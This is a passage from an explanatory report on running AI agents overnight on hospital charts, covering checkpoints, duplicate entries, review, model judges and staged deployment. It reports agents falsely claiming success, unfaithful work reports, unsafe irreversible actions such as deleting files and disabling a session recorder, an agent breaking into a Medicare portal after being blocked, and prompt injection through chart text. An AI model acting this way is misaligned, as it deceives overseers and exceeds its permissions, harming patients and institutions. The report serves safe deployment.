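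The hospital can't apply that rule to every field. With 100 independent fields that are each missing 4% of the time, the rule would stop the run needlessly about one night in five, compared with about one night in 43 for ten fields. The hospital should therefore watch a handful of values that nearly every patient has.

With the new template, the agent records wrong values but leaves none missing. Suppose the old procedure report listed only the amount of contrast dye the patient received. The new one lists the amount the staff opened before the amount the patient received, and the agent takes the first number. A dose of 200 mL instead of 130 mL is plausible for any one patient, so a check for impossible values won't catch the error. Comparing the doses with last month's average would show the jump after a few charts. Better still, the software can record which template each note uses and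 hold back any chart whose template nobody has tested.

Stopping the agent causes little disruption for a registry, because the abstractors can run the remaining charts the next night. It causes more if the agent is preparing medication histories for the morning's patients, since the pharmacists then have to take those histories themselves. In that case the stop rule should also alert somebody on duty.

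### The restart

After each chart, the software saves a checkpoint that records how far the work has got. When the server comes back after 03:10, the agent can resume at chart 28 without repeating the first 27. But the registry database had already stored the entry for chart 28 when the restart cut off the confirmation. The checkpoint still lists the chart as unsaved, so the agent enters it again.

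*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests what agents do when a confirmation gets lost, using non-medical tasks such as charging a card or sending an email. Leading models instructed to act exactly once created a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether the first attempt had worked. Weaker models created duplicates in 18%. Software that automatically resends a request when no confirmation arrives cut the share of runs in which the action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

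The reliable way to prevent duplicate registry entries is to give each entry a unique key, so that the database rejects a second entry with the same key. In the study's comparison of one model across different agent programs, duplicates disappeared once every tool used such keys.

The procedure number works as the key here because it stays the same when the agent tries again and differs between procedures. If the software generated a new key for each attempt, the two entries for chart 28 would have different keys and the duplicate would get through. A key based on the patient's number would block the legitimate entry for the man's second stent. The same precaution is much more urgent for medication orders, since a duplicate order could become a second dose.

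### Forty entries, one chart missing

By 06:30 the registry database contains 40 entries for 40 procedures, but two entries are for chart 28 and none is for chart 33. A program that compares only the totals will miss this error. To catch it, the program has to compare the procedure numbers in the registry with those on the list of procedures. It should also check that every required field holds either a value or a reason for the blank.

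The agent's closing message can't replace this check. The previous section described agents that wrote an order into a plan but never created it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success for work they haven't done. It used 9,876 published runs by eight model families on simulated customer service, where a program had compared the final database with the correct result.

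| Type of task | Runs | Failed runs | Failures that the agent reported as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

In the airline and retail tasks together, about one run in ten ended with a false claim of success. At that rate, four charts in a batch of 40 would be wrong or missing even though the agent had reported them as done. The rate for registry work could be very different. The telecom result suggests that a check by someone other than the agent might lower it, because in those tasks the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked. Advani points out that one such setting isn't enough to prove the cause.

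Language models did poorly when Advani had five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read an agent's run and judge whether it had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. They tended to count a run as a success if it ended with a confident message. A simple statistical program based on word frequencies scored 0.83. Newer models may do better, but a hospital doesn't need either method when a program can check the database for chart 33's entry.

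Partial checks can mislead too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to give new, rebuilt and recovered database tables the same indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but its program skipped the indexes for some tables. Similarly, a registry test could confirm that every chart has an entry without checking whether the agent read the whole chart.

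*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found a different problem with relying on an agent's own reports. In one set-up, the software ended a run if the model left out a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. A hospital that based its stop rule on such markers would halt many sound runs. The paper recommends using the agent's reports to diagnose problems, and relying on system events wherever possible to determine the state of the work.

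Independent checks also help the agent itself. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compared agents that write software with agents that operate a computer through the screen. The programming agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. The screen-operating agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks. Chart work gives an agent less of this feedback, so the hospital has to build the tests.

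### What the abstractors find in the morning

The software should record when the agent read each chart. Before the hand-over, a program can then search for anything the hospital has added or corrected since, and send chart 6 back to the agent because of its late creatinine. Registries can also avoid most late results by waiting a few weeks after discharge. Medication reconciliation can't wait, and if the agent drafts a list at 01:00 and the night physician stops a drug at 04:00, the list is wrong before the morning round. The list should therefore show the time of the last search.

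For each answer, the log should record the document and passage the agent used, the time, and the versions of the model and the instructions. If an abstractor discovers the smoking error three weeks later, she can then find and recheck only the answers the agent gave under the faulty instructions, instead of reopening every chart it has worked on.

A program, not the agent, should compile the morning report from these records. For this batch, it would list 39 entries for review and mark chart 33 as unread because of its length. It would also show that the agent reread charts 21 to 25 after the outage and that the smoking and contrast answers are on hold. The abstractors would then know where to start.

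### Stanford's nightly summaries

The closest evidence from a working hospital comes from MedAgentBrief, a tool that works overnight to draft a summary of each patient's hospital stay. Stanford researchers tested it on a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital from 1 August to 11 October 2025, and *JAMA Network Open* published the results on 8 May 2026. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the unit's 11 physicians received the drafts by secure email every morning and could ignore them.

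*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* sets out the fixed steps the tool follows. A language model first writes a draft from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then goes through the remaining notes in date order, adds what is important and tags each new statement with its source note. A final pass checks for claims that the notes don't support. The pilot used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model. The tool doesn't choose its own searches, so it is less of an agent than the one in the invented hospital.

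Over ten weeks the AI produced 1,274 summaries, or about 18 a night. Physicians used its text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%). They rated 100 summaries before editing and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two.

Physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 of the 100 summaries and rated one as likely to cause moderate harm. That leaves 11 with a possibility of mild harm, although Stanford reports 21, which would bring the total to 110. The summary rated as moderate described a patient who had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent an unrelated infection. Two independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

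These ratings probably make the summaries look somewhat better than they were. Physicians rated 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't, so the sample contains few rejected drafts. The 25% figure also includes only omissions that physicians noticed. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the paper's conclusion that physicians could identify the omissions during review, but any they overlooked would not be in the data.

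Omissions from a summary matter most when the physician barely knows the patient. April Liang, a Stanford physician and one of the researchers, found the summaries especially useful for complex patients whom she met shortly before discharge. One summary drew her attention to a patient's anaemia. If it had left the anaemia out, she might not have noticed the omission.

The tool's design avoided several of the failures in the invented batch. It sent emails and did not need to create entries in the record, so a restart could at worst produce a second email. A physician who received no summary for a patient could notice the same morning. The tool still missed late information, because it ran at midnight and could not include anything physicians wrote on the day of discharge.

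The pilot therefore supports overnight drafting for a physician who knows the patient and will read the result that day. It is much weaker evidence for an agent that fills in thousands of registry fields, most of which nobody may read again. The tool stayed in routine use until April 2026, when Stanford replaced it with a similar one from its record vendor.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

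A batch agent should have its own account with only the permissions the job requires. For registry abstraction, it needs to read the record and save drafts in one registry table. It doesn't need to create orders, send messages or delete anything, so the account shouldn't allow those actions. The permissions can expire at 07:00.

The agent's account should also give access to only the charts of the 39 patients in the batch. Permissions for automated jobs often cover a type of data, such as laboratory results, for every patient in the hospital. In that case, a program between the agent and the record has to check each search against the queue and refuse any patient number that isn't in it. This also protects the privacy of other patients, whose charts the agent has no reason to open.

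The agent also does not need access to the open internet. If the model runs on the hospital's own servers, as at Saint-Luc, the hospital can block all outside connections. If a vendor hosts the model, the hospital can allow only the connection to that vendor.

Limits on what an agent can do overnight matter partly because a language model receives its instructions and the patient's chart as text in the same input, and can mistake one for the other. A referral letter may contain a sentence such as "please send all results to our clinic", which its writer meant for a secretary. An agent with a messaging tool might act on it. Somebody could also plant such a sentence, for example in a document a patient uploads. Telling the model to treat the chart only as data reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. An agent that can't send messages will at worst write a wrong answer in a draft.

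Agents also take harmful steps without any text instructing them to. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports 65 unsafe actions in the runs it audited. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Many came late in a long run, when the agent was running out of room in its context and deleted files to keep going. One agent shut down the program recording its session, and the test still counted the task as solved. The log should therefore be on a system that the agent can't change.

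An agent can also get past the limits of outside systems, as an incident in Australia shows. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The portal held only aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

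The case shows that an agent refused by one system may try another, but we can't infer from it how likely a hospital product is to do so, because this agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI discovered the breach only in August, when it reviewed old runs, and told the Australian government in September. It has since begun monitoring test runs in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet activity, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). A hospital can apply the same approach on a smaller scale by having the software halt the batch the first time the agent requests a patient, a tool or a connection outside its permissions.

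## Can reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Software checks will miss some of an agent's wrong answers, and hospitals rely on people to catch them. "There always needs to be a physician in the loop," Jeffrey Ferranti, Duke Health's chief digital officer, told Becker's. How many mistakes reviewers catch depends on what they review and how. Experiments with planted errors suggest that clinicians often accept a wrong answer even when they could check it.

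### Four kinds of review

Suppose an agent has drafted 40 registry entries containing nearly 6,800 answers. Abstractors could check every answer, a random sample, or only the doubtful ones. They could also redo some of the work blind, answering the questions from the chart before seeing the agent's answers.

| Kind of review | Errors it can reveal | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer, against the passage the agent cites | Wrong values and misread passages | Evidence the agent didn't cite, and errors the reviewer accepts too quickly |
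| A random sample | Mistakes that recur in many charts | Rare mistakes, and individual errors outside the sample |
| Doubtful answers only | Mistakes on questions known to be hard | Mistakes that nothing marked as doubtful |
| Blind redoing | Overlooked documents, omissions and convincing wrong answers | Mistakes that the person makes too |

A reviewer who checks every item in an agent's output is less likely to catch omissions in medication reconciliation than in registry abstraction. A registry has a fixed list of questions, so an unanswered one appears as a blank field, but nothing in the agent's list of medication discrepancies shows the pharmacist that one is missing.

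Reviewers catch the most mistakes by redoing the work without seeing the agent's answers, but this takes as long as doing the work without an agent. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* (2026), two people extracted pain and improvement scores for 26 patients without seeing the answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot matched them on 121 of 130 scores and found a pain score they had missed. The manual work took about 30 minutes per patient, while the researchers spent only a few seconds per patient checking Copilot's output. That is enough time to see whether an answer looks plausible, but not to reread ten pages of notes.

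### Why a missing fact is harder to find

Suppose an agent summarises a woman's chart before surgery and makes two mistakes. It writes that she is allergic to penicillin and cites a clinic note, but that note records a negative allergy test. It also leaves out a dangerous reaction to the anticoagulant heparin, recorded only in a 2019 letter. The reviewer can open the cited note and correct the penicillin error in seconds. Nothing in the summary points to the letter, so the reviewer would have to search the chart to find the heparin reaction.

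*For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes, also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. The experimental evidence is less clear. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and did no better with factual errors. Messages are short, so a gap in one may be easier to notice than a gap in a summary of a long chart. The result mainly gives reason to doubt that reviewers reliably catch false statements.

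Review can still remove many errors. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a language model's mistakes may be harder to catch, because they usually read smoothly, whereas a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

### Wrong advice can overturn a correct judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. The paper also recounts an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when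 it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Newer experiments use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct recommendations.

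The average includes three cases without planted errors, so the drop on the other three was probably about twice as large. Automation bias explains only part of that drop, because physicians who recognised and ignored the wrong advice still lacked the help that the other group received. A third group without any AI would have shown how much of the difference came from being misled.

Hospitals often expect links to sources to solve this problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its citations and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

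In 48 decisions, however, the physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. If the physician thought that none of the citations supported the model's answer, she nearly always kept her own (23 of 25 decisions). If she thought at least one did, she kept her own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so they may have rated the sources more favorably when they already found the answer convincing. Still, a link to the chart seems to protect against a wrong answer only if the reviewer notices that the source doesn't support it.

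People also rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Yet the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all recorded an answer first, and many still gave up a correct one. A hospital that has abstractors redo charts blind should therefore keep their original answers and have someone else settle the disagreements.

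A warning about the particular case may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, which was averaged from three other models and shown as a number and a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show which of the two kinds of accuracy information helped.

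Some experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples (about 7%). Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students.

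The problem also occurs with people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label.

All of these experiments tested diagnosis or image reading, not chart abstraction. In the two ChatGPT trials, half of the cases also contained planted errors. An abstractor who finds errors in 4% of answers has less reason to stay alert than a physician who sees a wrong recommendation in half of cases. Reviewers of a mostly accurate agent might therefore miss a larger share of its errors, but nobody seems to have measured this for registry work.

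### One abstractor's account

In *AI-enabled clinical data abstraction* (January 2026), Pamela Ashenfelter, a nurse with more than 30 years' experience, recalls that when her team began using Carta Healthcare's Lighthouse software, she at first double-checked everything, which added to her workload. Her trust grew when the software found details she might have missed, such as a laboratory value deep in a note.

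She now trusts its output "completely" and accepts its results for straightforward day-surgery and overnight patients. For longer stays, she still reads the discharge summary and checks the conditions. An average case takes her 15 to 22 minutes, down from more than 30, and a complex one takes about 90 minutes, down from five hours or more.

This is one person's testimony, and she is connected to the product through feedback sessions with Carta's product team. Her trust may be well founded, because the software improved while she used it. But once a reviewer stops checking a group of cases, she no longer sees the errors in them, so her confidence isn't evidence that the software is still accurate.

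Ashenfelter also reports that her agreement with other abstractors improved, which is better evidence than her impression. But she gives no figures and doesn't say whether the others used the same software. If they did, a mistake they all accepted would count as agreement.

### Duke's trial of Scout

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, a preprint by Gao, Balu and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of Scout, an agent whose work clinicians at Duke Health had to check themselves. Scout searches a patient's notes, laboratory results and uploaded documents, and links each claim to its source. The 20 participants came from seven specialties and included physicians, trainees, nurses and transplant coordinators.

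Each participant completed ten cases, such as preparing a patient's history for a meeting of cancer specialists. They were randomly assigned to start with either five cases using Scout or five using the record alone. The physicians who had designed the tasks then graded the results without knowing which had been produced with Scout.

| Measure | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 9.7 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
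| Overall workload (0–100, lower is better) | 32.8 | 24.1 |
| Mental demand (0–100, lower is better) | 37.6 | 21.0 |
| Own view of performance (0–100, lower is better) | 20.1 | 24.9 |

Time per case fell by 37.6%, including the time participants spent writing requests and waiting for Scout. Gao and colleagues had decided in advance to accept a quality loss of up to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. With Scout, accuracy was 0.20 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61), relevance 0.05 points higher (−0.33 to 0.43) and completeness 0.84 points higher (0.44 to 1.24), so all three met the standard.

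The gain in completeness is encouraging because omissions may be the hardest mistakes for a reviewer to see. Participants still thought they had performed slightly worse with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of information they haven't found themselves.

The trial didn't measure whether participants caught Scout's mistakes. The researchers planted no errors, and they didn't report how many of Scout's own errors participants corrected. Senior physicians graded only the finished work. Good results could mean that participants fixed a flawed draft, or that they barely checked an accurate one. Such light checking would be a problem if a later version of Scout made more errors. Gao and colleagues call for a closer analysis of omissions and false statements.

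Ferranti's summary of the trial for Becker's was somewhat more favourable than the preprint. He said cognitive workload fell by 40% to 50%, but in the preprint, overall workload fell by 27% and mental demand by 44%. He also said Scout's summaries were as good as or better than those of senior clinicians, but the trial compared people using Scout with people not using it, and only seven of the 20 participants were attending physicians. In early July 2026, Duke opened Scout to all its physicians and advanced practice providers who complete training.

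### Reviewing only the doubtful answers

Checking every answer would use up much of the time the agent saves, so a hospital may want people to review only answers to the kinds of question the agent often gets wrong. Suppose a batch contains 5,000 answers to direct questions, such as whether a patient went home on a certain drug, and 1,000 answers to questions about the timing of events. The accuracies below are close to those for the same kinds of question in the catheterisation registry.

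| Kind of answer | Number | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5,000 | 96% | 200 |
| Timing | 1,000 | 62% | 380 |
| All | 6,000 | 90% | 580 |

A reviewer who checks only the timing answers examines 17% of the work and can find at most 380 of the 580 errors (66%). A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 97 errors, so choosing answers by type is about four times as productive.

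The reviewer finds 66% of all errors only if she catches every one she is shown. If she catches three quarters of those, she finds 285, or 49% of the total. If she catches a third, as the physicians who reviewed patient messages did at best, she finds about 127, or 22%.

The other 200 errors are among the 5,000 answers that nobody opens. A random sample of 250 of these answers would contain about ten errors. Correcting them would barely reduce the total, but the sample would show that the error rate is probably between 2% and 7%. If a new note template raised the rate to 10%, a sample of the same size would contain about 25 errors, and the abstractors would notice the increase.

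The example may also make selective review look better than it would be in practice, because timing questions are a much smaller part of a real registry. In the 25 catheterisation charts that Matheson and colleagues studied, only about 100 of 4,214 answers concerned timing, and they contained about 9% of the errors. Timing questions and questions that need clinical interpretation together contained roughly a third. Most of the errors were scattered across questions that the model usually answered correctly.

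Accuracy measured for each question, or disagreement between two models, is a better basis for choosing what to review than the agent's own flags on doubtful answers. The models in that study rarely declined to answer, even when they were wrong.

### A model that checks the agent

A second language model, called a model judge, can read every run, which no hospital could afford to have people do. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) tested such judges on tasks from MedAgentBench, the simulated record system described earlier.

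Ghafouri made 416 copies of 193 correct runs and planted one fault in each copy. Six open-weight models judged the faulty and the correct runs separately. When the models saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones. The results below come from models that also saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data the record returned. The last column shows the results of a program that applied fixed rules to the same runs.

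| Planted fault | Runs | Average judge | Majority of six judges | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Order decision contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
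| Action reported but never done | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All faults | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The judges did worst when the agent misreported a value, which is the fault closest to registry work. In nine of 40 sampled runs that they had passed as safe, the judges noted in their explanations that the value contradicted the record. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judges improved their detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points. An explanation may make a wrong number more convincing to a model, as a citation can to a physician.

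MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. None of the other judges missed any.

On average, the judges wrongly flagged 6% of correct runs. False alarms make up a larger share of warnings when faults are rare. If 1% of runs contained a fault, a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, and that share would rise to 63% if 5% of runs did.

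At Duke, GPT-4.1 reviewed 187 claims that Scout had made about five patients and flagged 17 as unsupported, but Gao and colleagues found that the charts supported 11 of those. All 170 claims that GPT-4.1 accepted were correct, so it let no false claims through in this small sample. The method checks only what Scout wrote, so it gives little information about what Scout left out.

Fox, of the AI evaluation company Composo, and colleagues tested whether model judges catch omissions. They made pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and had eight designs of model judge score each note. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

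The judges improved when they had to list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones, so it still missed most of the flawed notes. Listing the facts would be harder for an agent's chart summary, because the source is a whole record instead of one conversation.

### When two models make the same mistake

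Alwakeel and colleagues used a second model to check the labels in their registry of blood clots in the lungs. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 labels each scan report, noting for example whether there is a clot and whether the heart shows signs of strain. A smaller model, Phi-4, labels the same report independently. The software accepts every label on which the two models agree and sends the rest to a person.

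On 500 reports from two sources, people had to review only the labels on which Llama and Phi-4 disagreed, which were fewer than 4% of the total. Phi-4 had corrected a mistake by Llama in only 24% to 40% of these disagreements. In the others, Phi-4 was wrong or one of the models had produced output that the software couldn't read. The large model took about two minutes per report and a person about a minute and a half, so the method saves labour but not processing time.

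Nobody reviews the labels the models agree on. Alwakeel and colleagues report that, for findings such as the clot's location and strain on the heart, at least 90% of the labels both models marked as present were correct, so up to one in ten of these could be wrong and still enter the registry.

Rare findings are a particular risk. If 1% of reports describe one type of clot and both models always miss it, they can agree on every report and still be right 99% of the time. When Alwakeel and colleagues used Gemma 3 as the second model alongside Llama, the two never agreed that some rare findings were present, including a large clot across the point where the main lung artery divides.

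How much a second model helps therefore depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 400 of 10,000 yes-or-no answers. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about 16. If half of their errors coincide, both will be wrong on 200, and the software will accept all of them.

Errors coincide partly because models learn from much of the same text and may give an ambiguous phrase the same usual meaning. They may also receive the same incomplete chart or unclear definition. If two models treat "arrival" as the triage time, both will give the same wrong answer for every patient who came by ambulance. In Ghafouri's test, combining all six judges only raised the score for separating faulty runs from correct ones from 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. On misreported values, a majority vote did worse than the average judge because the judges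 that detected the fault were usually outvoted.

### Where fixed rules do better

A fixed rule works best when the requirement is exact. For example, the agent must look up a potassium result before it orders potassium. The rule gives the same verdict every time, and a fluent explanation can't change it. Ghafouri's program caught every skipped check of this kind.

The program missed every wrong code, while a majority of the judges found them all. The program's rules didn't cover whether a code fit the request, which the judges could assess.

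Together, the program and a majority of the judges caught 97% of the planted faults. The 3% they missed must all have been misreported values, because they caught every fault of the other seven kinds. But Ghafouri knew which kinds of fault she would plant, and the program's rules covered most of them. The tasks were also short and simulated, with only one fault per run. A hospital's agent will make some mistakes that nobody wrote a rule for, so the combination would probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

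When the answer is in a structured field, a hospital can guard against misreported values without a judge. The agent identifies the entry, such as the last creatinine before the procedure, and a program copies the number and unit into the registry. This prevents the agent from miscopying a value, though it can still choose the wrong entry.

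## What should a hospital require before it deploys such an agent?

A hospital can introduce an agent in four stages, giving it more influence on patient care only after it passes a test at the previous stage. This sequence is a proposal based on the failures described in earlier sections, and no regulator prescribes it.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the hospital learns | What should open the next stage |
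|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Works on past charts, cut off at a chosen moment | How accurate the agent is, by type of question and patient | The agent passes an acceptance test with a pass mark fixed in advance |
| Silent mode | Works on live records, with its output hidden from those who treat the patient | Whether it copes with late results, outages and new note templates | It does as well on live patients as on old charts |
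| Draft mode | Prepares entries that a named person approves | Whether staff do better work with the agent than without it | The approved work is at least as good, and blind checks find almost no errors in one narrow kind of action |
| Limited action | Carries out that kind of action without prior approval | Whether the low error rate lasts | No further stage |

Replaying old charts takes few resources, and the hospital can repeat it after every change to the agent. The hospital can also choose the charts, for example to include more patients on methotrexate than it would see in an ordinary month. But replay can't test an interview with a patient, and an old chart no longer shows which results arrived late.

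Before a silent-mode test starts, the hospital has to decide how to handle urgent warnings in the hidden output. For example, the agent might warn that a patient's weekly methotrexate has become a daily order, which could seriously harm her if nobody reads the warning until the test ends. A pharmacist outside the ward should read the most serious warnings the same day and phone the ward when one is correct. The call doesn't invalidate the test as long as the software has already saved the agent's output.

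In draft mode, the hospital should score the work after clinicians have edited it, because they may correct a poor draft or spoil a good one. It should also plant errors to test whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors in medication lists should be confined to practice charts, where they can't reach a patient. A high approval rate doesn't by itself justify moving to the last stage. If pharmacists approve 99% of drafts, the agent may be excellent or the pharmacists may have stopped checking. The hospital can find out which only by having someone redo some cases without seeing the drafts.

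### How far each task should go

The agent should never move beyond draft mode for starting, stopping or changing a drug. The next dose may be only hours away, so a daily audit would find some errors after the patient had taken the drug. The agent could still do a few related tasks without approval, such as requesting a pharmacy's dispensing record or adding a question to the pharmacist's daily list. A mistake in these tasks would waste time but would not change the treatment.

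A lab trend is harmless until someone acts on it, so a hospital could let the agent automatically post a table of creatinine values with their dates, units and baseline. The agent's interpretation needs more care, because a physician who reads "no significant change" may not open the results herself, and an urgent warning may lead her to stop a drug at once. The hospital could have the interpretation marked as unreviewed until a clinician confirms it.

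A hospital can give the agent the most autonomy in registry abstraction, because staff can correct answers until the hospital submits them. It can also set the agent's permissions separately for each question. In the lymphoma study at Essen (Çinar-Koraş and colleagues), ten of the 74 questions accounted for 182 of the 253 answers that physicians rejected. They rejected about 18% of the answers to those ten questions and about 1% of the answers to the other 64. A hospital with similar results could let the agent save answers to the 64 questions and have staff spot-check them before submission. Abstractors would still approve every answer to the other ten.

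A hospital would first have to confirm the 1% on new charts, because picking out the worst questions after seeing the results makes the remaining ones look a little better than they are. A specialist at Essen had also refined the questions on some of the study's own patients, which could raise the scores further. A hospital should use separate charts for tuning and testing.

### Setting the acceptance test

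The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before it runs the agent, and weight errors by the harm they could do. The figures below, for 300 admissions, are invented, but the error rates under present practice are close to those Cornish and colleagues found in Toronto.

| Possible harm | Weight per error | Errors, present practice | Errors, agent's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 1 | 170 | 60 |
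| Moderate | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Severe | 100 | 15 | 25 |
| Total errors | | 275 | 135 |
| Weighted total | | 2,570 | 3,060 |

The agent makes half as many errors but has the worse weighted score, because it makes more of the dangerous ones. The weights are a matter of judgement, and with a weight of 50 for severe harm, the two scores would be almost equal, at 1,820 and 1,810. A hospital should therefore set the weights before it sees the results, since it could otherwise choose weights that give the answer it wants. It should also set a separate limit on severe errors, which avoiding minor errors such as spelling mistakes cannot offset. At least two clinicians should rate each error, because clinicians often disagree about severity.

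An average can also hide poor results for some kinds of answers or patients. Physicians at Essen accepted nearly all answers overall but only 79.8% of those given as tables, such as treatment timelines. Acceptance ranged from 82.4% to 100% across patients, and only seven of the 99 had every answer accepted. For medication lists, a hospital should report separate results for patients who take ten or more drugs, need an interpreter or come from another hospital. The recommendations in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, likewise include tests on local data and regular checks for bias.

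The agent's score means little without a human score on the same charts. For registry work, that score can come from a second abstractor who answers the questions blind. For medication lists, the agent should be compared with the process it would change. An agent may do better than an admitting physician who has two minutes but worse than a pharmacist who has 24 minutes, so a hospital that already has pharmacists on its admissions ward needs to know how the agent compares with them.

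The hospital should also run the agent on each chart at least three times and pass it on that chart only if every run passes, because staff on the ward won't be able to choose the best of three runs.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a share p of cases. The chance that a test of n independent cases reveals none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 5%. A clean test of 300 cases therefore still allows a true rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general:

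Highest plausible error rate after a clean test ≈ 3/n

To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the hospital needs 3,000 clean cases. If the test reveals an error or two, it needs more.

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | About 475 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

On a service that admits 20 patients a day, a rate of 1% means a serious error every five days, and 0.1% means one every 50 days. The service would need 15 days of silent mode to collect 300 patients and five months to collect 3,000. Even after five months without a serious error, the hospital couldn't rule out a rate of seven a year, which is another reason to keep medication changes in draft mode.

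The cases must be independent. Two catheterisation charts contain more than 300 answers, but a misreading that affects one chart will probably affect the other, so they are closer to two cases than to 300. Three runs on each of 100 patients count as 100 cases. The rule also applies separately to each group of patients. If only 30 of the 300 take an anticoagulant, their true error rate could still be nearly 10% even if the test finds no errors among them, so the hospital should include more of these patients.

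Repeated attempts also make a pass less convincing. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test by luck. If a vendor submits ten such versions, each tested on new charts, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The hospital should therefore count every attempt, including failures.

### After launch

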